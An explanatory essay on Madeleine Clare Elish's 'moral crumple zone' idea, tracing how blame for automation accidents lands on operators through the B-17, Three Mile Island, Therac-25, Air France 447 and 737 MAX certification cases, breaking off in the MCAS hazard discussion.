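# Pilot error and the moral crumple zone: how blame for automation accidents reaches the human operator, and what liability law does about it

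## What the moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The operator may be a pilot, a driver or a power station controller. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, applied the phrase to airline pilots in *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (Slate, 2016). Elish made the full argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019).

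The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to collapse in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it that way.

Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies that they had little control and were blamed for more than they controlled. Both claims need evidence, because operators do make mistakes, sometimes terrible ones. The term doesn't apply, for example, to a pilot who flies into a hill despite having a sound aircraft, clear instruments and time to think.

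### Four meanings of blame

During the Second World War, American B-17 bombers kept crashing on landing, although the pilots were well trained and the aircraft worked as designed. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, recounts how the military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis traced the crashes to the cockpit controls. The controls for the wing flaps and the landing gear were side by side, looked nearly the same, and were used one after the other. Under stress, pilots retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Pilots of the C-47, whose two controls were apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

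The question of who was to blame when a B-17 ended up on its belly combines four questions. One is what caused the accident. The pilot moved the wrong lever, and the aircraft would have stayed on its wheels if the pilot had moved the right one, so both the pilot and whoever laid out the cockpit helped cause it. Most accidents have many causes, and naming one does not rule out the others.

An investigator's finding is an official account of why an accident happened, written to prevent future accidents. Some bodies, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), issue a formal "probable cause", which is not a finding of legal liability. "Pilot error" is an explanation that attributes the accident to what the crew did or failed to do.

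Moral blame is the judgment that a person deserves reproach. It depends on whether the person could have known what was going on and could have changed it. These are roughly the "epistemic and causal conditions" of moral responsibility named in *Don't blame me*, a study of people who oversee AI systems (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026). A tired pilot who reached for the wrong one of two near-identical levers could have changed the outcome but was badly placed to notice the mistake.

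Legal liability is the punishment a court imposes in a criminal case or the compensation it orders in a civil one. Someone who did nothing wrong can still be liable, as when an employer must pay for an employee's fault at work.

These four do not always go together, and treating one as proof of another causes a good deal of unfairness. B-17 pilots did pull the wrong lever, but it did not follow that they were careless, or that more careful pilots would have solved the problem.

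### Doubts about pilot error before Elish

Two of Chapanis's successors at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, turned this kind of investigation into a research programme. In 1947 they used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. They observed that engineers customarily dealt with mechanical failures, while the people in charge of selection and training dealt with pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones instead started from the premise that many accidents result directly from how designers shape equipment and where they place it. Walsh reports that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with the controls.

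Their companion report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments, 13 per cent of which were misreadings of the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Fitts and Jones concluded that the errors were not confined to any particular group of pilots or level of experience, and that proper instrument design should be able to eliminate most of them, though only after much more research. The report's title puts "pilot-error" in quotation marks. Pilots volunteered accounts of mistakes they had made or seen, and there was no count of flights to compare them with, so the figures show that ordinary competent pilots made these errors but not what share of crashes bad design caused. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the classification of control errors to people driving cars and using computers and found very similar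 mistakes in both.

The distribution list of the instrument report includes Jerome Lederer, at an association of air insurance underwriters in New York. Lederer became a leading figure in accident investigation, and in 1974 he objected in the magazine *Air Line Pilot* that classifying an accident as pilot error does not explain why it happened. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) quotes the categories he wanted instead. They separate errors caused by the aircraft's design from errors due to ignorance, environment, or psychological and social causes. Another category covers deliberate departures from good practice, so Lederer still thought some pilots could be at fault.

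Elish and her co-author Tim Hwang found the contradiction in their title while writing a history of the autopilot. From the start, the press described automatic flight as nearly perfect. A 1916 headline described a device that "makes airships foolproof". In 1947 *Time* described a military aircraft crossing the Atlantic under automatic control while most of its crew played cards and read books. Yet when aircraft crashed, official explanations repeatedly blamed the crew. After a Lockheed Electra lost both engines shortly after takeoff in 1934, the US Bureau of Air Commerce gave the probable cause as pilot error, for failing to try the right fuel tank. In the same report, the Bureau noted that the fuel gauge had not worked adequately and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used. Elish and Hwang called the operator in such cases a "liability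 sponge", who absorbs the liability for actions that many people and devices shared.

### The pilot in command

A short federal rule is behind much of this. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3), in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. Regulators have since written nearly the same words into the rule for people who fly small drones from the ground, the eCFR's *Remote pilot in command*.

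There is a good case for the rule, because someone on board has to be able to decide at once and overrule the autopilot if necessary. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares the position to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail, since the pilot may break the other flight rules in an emergency but, in exchange for that authority, cannot pass the responsibility to anyone else. A rule that left responsibility vague might well leave authority vague too.

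Elish and Hwang were troubled by how far courts had extended the pilot's responsibility. On their reading, the pilot, and usually the airline, is responsible for the flight whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it, or makes a mistake because it gave false information. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court attributed the crash to the pilot's misuse of other instruments and decision not to engage the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The court counted the manual's warning of this danger as a guard.

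Manufacturers sometimes lose. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturer, on evidence that the autopilot had been on and had caused a malfunction at the moment of disengagement. The rule allows this because it makes the pilot directly but not solely responsible. Elish and Hwang add that such wins are very rare and that crashes tend to destroy the evidence. Either a shortage of proof or a bias against pilots could explain why the wins are rare, and there are too few cases to tell which.

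### Elish's argument

The 2019 article builds on this history in a series of steps.

The idea of the moral crumple zone starts with how control is divided in a modern automated system. The people who write the software and lay out the displays decide what the operator can see and do. Managers decide on training and maintenance, regulators decide what to inspect, and the machine does most of the work. The operator has only part of the control, and often only at the moment when the automation hands it back, sometimes without warning.

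The pilot-in-command rule, which holds the pilot responsible for the flight, has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying. Elish objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, although designers and system architects are human too. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it does, and that automation has made flying much safer.

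Automation also weakens the human skills it depends on in an emergency. People who mostly monitor a system get out of practice and become less attentive, and then have to take over in the worst conditions. Elish's main aviation example is Air France 447, whose crew lost control in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

Certification, the process by which a regulator approves equipment as safe, is central to the argument. Elish writes that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the human pilot the specified time to take control. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets that time at three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and at one second in manoeuvring and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind either figure. The time is counted only from when the pilot recognises the malfunction, so the test does not cover a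 pilot who never works out what has happened. Regulators certify the autopilot as a piece of equipment, and on Elish's account no certificate covers the autopilot and pilot working together. If an accident results from the interaction between the two, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only part that can have failed.

The guidance Elish cites covers small aeroplanes and airships, not airliners such as the Airbus A330 of Air France 447. Its figures in seconds therefore illustrate her reasoning but do not show what regulators required of that aircraft.

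This is also why she insists that the term means more than a scapegoat. People choose a scapegoat, but in a moral crumple zone the division between certified machine and responsible human determines in advance who will be blamed. This can happen even when everyone involved is acting in good faith.

### Three Mile Island

Elish's fullest example outside aviation is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to let out pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water began to drain through it.

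The control room light for that valve showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators were used to holding the water at a set level and feared that the system was overfilling, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core lay uncovered for long periods, and more than a third of it melted, by Elish's account. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant.

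The operators clearly contributed to the accident. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the emergency cooling alone. It is less clear what they could have known at the time. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones, and some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The same type of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977, and operators there had also wrongly interfered with the cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company in writing to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions went out.

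Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report in May opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only in its last lines. In Elish's view, this coverage made the operators the plant's moral crumple zone.

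She sees the same tendency in the Kemeny report, and quotes its statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the major accident "would have been a minor incident". Read alone, that sentence supports her case well, but in the next one the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island extends the problem to the company's management and the agency in charge of nuclear safety. Just before the passage, the Commission also warns that by "people-related" problems it does not mean only the shortcomings of individuals. A few pages later it discusses earlier investigations that had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It agrees that the operators could have kept the event small, but says this "does not speak to the fundamental causes". Given the state of training, procedures and control room design, it thought an accident like this one was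 "eventually inevitable".

Still, the same report calls inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, so it can be quoted to support either view. The headlines are good evidence for Elish's pattern, and the Commission's report is better evidence that an official inquiry can state the operators' part plainly and also examine its causes.

### When the pattern appears

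Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. A technician was at the controls each time, but the blame went to the machine and its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an overdose at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The technician typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam, then moved the cursor up and corrected it with the speed of long practice. The software missed the correction while it was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, so the machine fired with settings that did not match. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose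 far below the prescribed one. The technician was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who was due to receive 180 rads, may have received as much as 25,000, and died five months later. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. After a second overdose in April, the technician remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, kept trying until they could produce the malfunction at will.

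Elish compares the Therac-25 case with Three Mile Island and Air France 447 to identify when moral crumple zones are likely. They form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before much is known. They are also more likely when the operator knew something was wrong and seemed to have a chance to fix it, as the reactor operators and pilots did. The Therac technician could not know about an overdose until a patient complained of pain. The Therac-25 also plainly failed to do what its makers intended, and such an egregious defect gives people something other than the operator to blame. In the other two cases, Elish argues, the automated system performed as designed.

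The Therac accidents became public about a year after the first overdose, not nearly two years as Elish writes. Leveson and Turner's chronology dates that overdose to 3 June 1985, and the *New York Times* report Elish cites appeared on 21 June 1986. Her point still holds, because the US Food and Drug Administration had already declared the machine defective by then. But three cases are few to draw conditions from, and the Tyler story suggests one she does not list, since the technician there was alive, remembered her keystrokes and had a physicist on her side.

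Leveson and Turner regard both "the operator did it" and "the software did it" as nearly useless explanations, since almost any cause of an accident is somebody's error and all complex software has faults. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same programming error as the Therac-25, but there the error only blew fuses, because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. AECL had left such protection out of the Therac-25.

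Writers on AI have since stretched the term, though *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing disasters, stays close to Elish. Its example is an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means to check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds moral crumple zones at Chernobyl and in the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and applies the label whether or not the operator could have helped to avoid the failure. Without the requirement of limited control, the term covers any operator who takes the blame when a large system fails, including one who deserves a good share of it.

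Elish's claim is narrower than many who cite her suggest. Her article concerns cultural perceptions of blame, chiefly American ones, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. Her definition does refer to operators bearing "moral and legal responsibilities", and she suggests that press coverage and official accident reports may bring these perceptions into formal proceedings, but she does not follow a case through the courts to show it. She also notes that perceptions of blame can harm people without a court case, because those who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

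## What the crew of Air France 447 faced

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009, carrying 216 passengers and 12 crew. About three hours and forty minutes later, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, the Airbus A330's autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after that, and everyone on board died.

Elish based her account of the flight partly on a journalist's retelling. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, published the most detailed evidence in its *Final Report* (2012), using both flight recorders, which a search team had raised from the seabed in 2011. The BEA's American counterpart is the NTSB, not the FAA as Elish writes, because the BEA does not regulate airlines. The BEA's findings also differ from Elish's on technical points that affect how much control the pilots had.

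### The pilots and the control laws

The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest at 2:02 a.m. universal time, eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The flying pilot, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The monitoring pilot, on the left, was 37 and had 6,547 hours. His 4,479 hours on the type were more than twice the captain's. The captain had nonetheless treated the younger man as his deputy, but had not said so with both copilots present. In the BEA's view, leadership passed to the monitoring pilot once the trouble began, though nobody formally handed it over.

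An A330 pilot steers with a small sidestick, which sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rules the computers use to translate stick movements are called control laws.

Under normal law, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor (how many times the aircraft's own weight its wings must carry), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers also limit pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle of attack the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Under normal law the aircraft won't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

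Alternate law keeps the same response to pulling and pushing the stick but removes the protection against stalling. Instead, a synthetic voice warns the pilots by repeating "stall", followed by a chirping sound. In the version that took effect on this flight, moving the stick sideways also controlled the wing surfaces directly, which the flying pilot was not used to at that altitude.

Control laws are separate from the autopilot. Normal law and alternate law both apply when a pilot flies by hand, and computers interpret the stick under both. On Air France 447, the change from normal to alternate law removed a limit on the mistakes a pilot could make. This differs from Elish's account, in which the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's under normal law and alternate law puts the pilot in primary control.

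### From lost airspeed to the stall warning

Aircraft measure airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The A330 has three, all heated. On this flight, ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them, which lowered the measured pressure and therefore the indicated speeds. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. The European certification standard for icing covered supercooled water, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40°C. Airbus had set stricter tests that included ice crystals, but according to the BEA no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet.

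At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded, and the flight control computers changed to alternate law. The speed shown on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds, without anyone touching a stick. The pilot flying said he had the controls and moved his stick left and back.

The pilot needed to correct the roll, but he did not need to raise the nose. He may have pulled back because his display showed a loss of about 300 feet that had not happened. The A330's computers use speed to correct their altitude reading, so the false speed reading made the displayed altitude drop. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees.

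The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" The warning should have lasted longer. The BEA concluded that the iced probes had probably made the airspeed readings much too low, which raised the angle of attack needed to trigger the warning.

By 2:10:16 he had said that they had lost the speeds. He then mentioned alternate law and read out fault messages from the central display. None of them stated that the airspeeds were unreliable. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led a crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

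The monitoring pilot noticed that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display was correct again at 2:10:36, after 29 seconds, and read 223 knots. The monitoring pilot then switched the right-hand display to another data source, apparently to give his colleague a valid speed. That source was still wrong, while the one he had replaced was about to recover, so he unintentionally prolonged the false reading on the flying pilot's display.

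### The stall

The continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees. The procedure at the time was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together. The flying pilot pushed the thrust levers to the take-off setting but pulled the stick back. Over the next minute, the horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three speed displays agreed at 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, then began to fall.

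The flight director may also have made it harder to push the nose down. It shows a pilot where to steer with two crossbars on the main display. The bars disappear when the computers lose too much air data and reappear automatically when two sources agree. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch them off, but they never did. In the BEA's reconstruction, the bars directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during most of the stall warning.

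The evidence that the pilot followed the flight director is weaker than the headline of a 2012 story in the trade publication AIN, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*. As AIN explains, the flight recorder could not record how the flight director behaved, so investigators had to reconstruct the data. The BEA established when the flight director's bars were visible but could only estimate their position, less accurately at some moments than at others. Of the seconds before the continuous warning, the BEA said that a nose-up cue did not encourage the pilot to push down as far as his colleague wanted.

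The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds, the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the stall had become much worse. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When all three measured speeds drop below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers included this rule because the sensors need enough airflow to work and might set off false alarms without it. Elish attributes the silence to the extreme angle, but the low measured speed disabled the warning.

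Soon after 2:12:15 the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning started again. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA matched two of those restarts to the flying pilot pulling back, so the pattern was less regular than Elish describes when she writes that the warning returned every time a pilot lowered the nose. A pilot using the alarm to decide which way to move the stick would have received contradictory signals. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, the BEA later recommended that the European regulator review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

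Neither pilot could easily see what the other's hands were doing. The two sidesticks are not linked, so moving one does not move the other, and at night in cloud there was no horizon outside to show the result. Both pilots can make inputs at the same time unless one takes priority, although Elish says that only one can be in control at a time. The monitoring pilot took priority at 2:11:37, and the flying pilot took it back almost immediately, without saying so. At about 2:13:47 both were moving their sticks at once.

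The cockpit had no direct display of angle of attack. A marker on the speed scale normally shows where the stall warning begins, but it disappears when the flight control computers reject the air data. At 2:12:02 both copilots said they had no valid displays. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. According to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the copilots never understood that they were in a stall.

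### Why monitoring is poor preparation

Long before this flight, researchers had described the difficulty of a handoff, the moment when automation returns control to a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Elish cites. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, leaving the operator to watch the machine and deal with whatever the designers could not foresee. This division of work causes the lack of practice that Elish describes.

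According to the BEA, Airbus's training manual stated that the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. The change to alternate law removed those protections.

Elish cites later research by Nadine Sarter and colleagues, which found that unused skills fade, and adds that the two copilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbuses. In the 30 days before the accident flight, the flying pilot had flown 61 hours but made only one landing and two take-offs. But the BEA found that crews lacked practical training in hand-flying at high altitude, so "skill loss", which implies that he had once learned to do this, is not quite the right description. He had done his stall exercises in 2004, in a smaller Airbus. Airlines taught stalls at low altitude, as a demonstration, and did not repeat the lesson when pilots moved to long-haul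 aircraft.

Monitoring also affects attention. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied what pilots think about while automation is flying, and Elish cites their 2014 work for the finding that awareness generally falls as automation increases. People whose minds wander take longer to notice a change and work out what it means. But mind-wandering is a limited explanation for Air France 447, because the cockpit recording gave no sign of drowsiness and the copilots had been discussing the storms, adjusting the radar and changing course. They were focused on turbulence and the chance of climbing out of the cloud, and no one mentioned the risk of losing airspeed readings in ice crystals.

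Startle, the brief shock of a sudden event, can cause abrupt movements and disrupt thinking. The BEA used it to explain the force of the flying pilot's first inputs. Simulators reproduce startle badly because trainees soon learn which failures to expect. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous 15 months, the flying pilot only four months before. In that exercise, the failure came shortly after take-off, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarms went off. Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

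The crew failed to act on a voice that repeated "stall" for 54 seconds. As possible explanations, the BEA cited experiments in which people under a heavy workload stopped responding to alarms, and others in which people favoured what they saw over what they heard when the two conflicted. A recent study of a piloting task appeared to confirm the effect. AeroSafety World (2012), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, mentions two other mistakes in its account of the accident: taking the stall warnings for false alarms, and taking the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. Pilots learned to fear overspeed as much as a stall, although it was much less dangerous in a modern airliner like this one.

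The flying pilot took control almost at once, so the handoff worked in the narrowest sense, but he did not understand what had gone wrong.

### What the BEA concluded

The BEA summarised the accident as a succession of six events. The first was the inconsistency between the measured airspeeds, which disconnected the autopilot and changed the control law. The other five concern the crew:

- Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
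- The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.
- The monitoring pilot was late to notice the deviation, and the flying pilot did not correct it enough.
- The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or react to it immediately.
- They never diagnosed the stall, so they took no action that could have ended it.

The BEA also asked whether another crew would have done the same, so its report is more than the finding of pilot error that this list alone suggests. Its answer varied by action. It found that surprise at the disconnection was natural and "cannot be considered as specific to this crew". The failure to carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed was not specific to them either. The investigators found the first hard pull on the stick "fairly easily understood", but not the pulling that followed.

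They ruled out a badly adjusted seat and offered several possible explanations. The pilot may have been concentrating on the roll, the speed or the fault messages. He may have been acting, more or less consciously, on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. He may have had too much to make sense of. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do, and the monitoring pilot's instructions to descend did not include a target altitude or pitch.

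The displays contributed greatly to this. The BEA argued that a crew can respond as the safety rules expect only if the signs of a problem are noticeable and credible, lead quickly to the right procedure, and aren't contradicted by anything that suggests a different action. On Air France 447, the autopilot's disconnection was far more noticeable than the loss of airspeed readings that caused it. The computers had detected a pattern typical of iced probes, but the crew got no message that would have let them diagnose the problem quickly.

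Training was the other main weakness. In simulators, pilots learned to avoid a stall or escape from its first signs, but not to recover from a fully developed one, because nobody had the flight data needed to simulate it. Elish calls recovery a "relatively simple problem", which is harder on the pilots than this evidence justifies. Of the three pilots' training records, only the captain's lists a stall exercise at a high cruising altitude, and that was on an older Airbus. He returned to the cockpit just as the stall warning stopped.

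The BEA issued 41 recommendations on subjects including training, cockpit design, certification and airline oversight. But when its director, Jean-Paul Troadec, summarised the cause, he focused on "a crew that had not understood the situation", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*.

### Other crews in the same ice

The case for pilot error is stronger than Elish's account suggests. Investigators simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10:00 and found that the flying pilot's inputs caused most of the aircraft's pitch movement. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The false speeds on the left-hand display lasted 29 seconds. On another flight, speed readings were continuously invalid for three minutes and twenty seconds, and the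 aircraft landed safely.

That flight was one of 13 earlier cases on A330s and A340s, from five airlines, for which the BEA had both flight data and crew reports. The autopilot disconnected in all 13 cases, the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight in 12, and the stall warning sounded in nine. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of flight and, apart from deliberate descents, within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. A defender of the pilot error explanation can fairly say that 13 crews coped with a very similar problem.

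It is less clear that they understood it. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, or even the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. None switched off the flight directors or tried to set the recommended pitch of 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. In two cases, a crew re-engaged the autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

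The BEA also compared the accounts of crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Few had turned to the procedure, and some said the number of warnings made it hard to choose a procedure. The crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the rest of what they saw.

Most of these pilots rightly held a normal cruising attitude or descended. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. These cases count against the Air France pilot because they show that a crew could survive without a correct diagnosis as long as nobody pulled the nose up and kept it there.

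Other pilots had first reacted as he did, though. In November 2003 the probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, well above the 6 at which the continuous warning began on Air France 447. But when the stall warning sounded, the TAM crew pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

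These comparisons are limited because the 13 cases are those with enough data to study, not a random sample, and conditions differed between them. They still help separate two parts of the blame. Trained crews commonly failed to recognise unreliable airspeed and apply the procedure, so that failure is little evidence of a fault particular to these pilots. Continuing to pull back on the stick was unusual, and it stalled the aircraft. The flying pilot had a great deal of physical control over the outcome but very little understanding of it. If he was a moral crumple zone, it was because of the limits on what he could have known, since the aircraft mostly did what his stick commanded.

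The manufacturer and the regulators had more time than the crew to consider the problem. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 cases in which ice or water had possibly blocked at least two probes in cruise. Nine of those cases happened in 2008. Air France pilots reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed in less than a year, and two captains warned that the failure could be destabilising. From September 2008 the airline repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. Airbus first replied that a newer type of probe was unlikely to help with ice crystals, then said in April 2009 that the newer type appeared to perform significantly better. The aircraft lost on 1 June still had the older type. The Paris courts later had to decide whether any of this conduct was criminal.

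Airbus had classified the sudden loss of airspeed as "major", the second-lowest of four grades of severity. It based the grade on the principle that crews were trained in a procedure for it. Airbus examined each of the 16 incidents, concluded that the systems had worked as designed, and left the grade unchanged. The European regulator also reviewed the cases. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, it wrote to the French authorities that there was no need to make new probes compulsory.

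## How the 737 MAX was certified on an assumption about pilots

Before a regulator certifies an airliner, the manufacturer must work out what would happen if each of the plane's systems failed. For some failures, that depends on the crew. If engineers assume that pilots will notice the failure and promptly correct it, it counts as less serious and the equipment doesn't have to be as reliable. Airbus graded the loss of airspeed readings on the A330 partly on this basis, and Boeing did the same for a malfunction of a piece of software on the 737 MAX.

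An assumption like this can set pilots up for blame before the aircraft flies. The pilot's response counts as a safeguard, but nobody has to show how often it fails, as they would for a sensor. If the crew doesn't respond as the engineers assumed, the crew looks like the only part that failed. Elish based this argument on guidance for small aeroplanes, and the 737 MAX provides evidence from an airliner.

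### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is a version of an older 737 with larger engines in redesigned housings. Early in the design work, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack and moderately high speeds. To counter this, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which it later extended to lower speeds.

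The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold that varied with speed, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Once the angle fell below the threshold, the software moved the stabiliser back.

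The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they did so, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger repeated nose-down commands. To stop this for good, the crew had to use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then trim the aircraft by hand.

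### Why Boeing graded the failure as "major"

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a system could fail and grade each by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade, or hazard classification, determines how rare the failure must be. The targets generally used for airliners are:

| Grade | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | May be more than 1 in 100,000 |
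| Major | Less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work for the crew | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | At most 1 in a billion |

Designers must also make sure that no single failure can have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely that failure is.

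Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if the software moved the stabiliser as far as it could. In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the grade.

In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing explained its assumption about pilots. It expected them to notice the stabiliser moving because the trim wheel beside them turned, the flight path changed or the control column became heavier. They could return to level flight using either the column or the trim. If the nose-down movement was continuous, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure for it.

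The NTSB listed four assumptions behind this assessment:

- Pilots can readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot will act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
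- Crews will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing said it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not just MCAS, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The problem is therefore wider than one company's mistake, because other manufacturers could have made the same assumptions about other aircraft.

The FAA was also poorly placed to question the grade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the FAA delegated the certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing in September 2016. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not receive a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

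### How the assumption changes the design

To see how much can depend on a pilot's prompt recovery, suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once every 100,000 flight hours, and each false reading makes the software push the nose down.

If engineers assume that the pilot will recover promptly, the expected effect of the failure is some extra work for the crew and a brief loss of control margin. The failure is then classified as "major", which sets a target probability of 1 in 100,000, and a single sensor meets that target.

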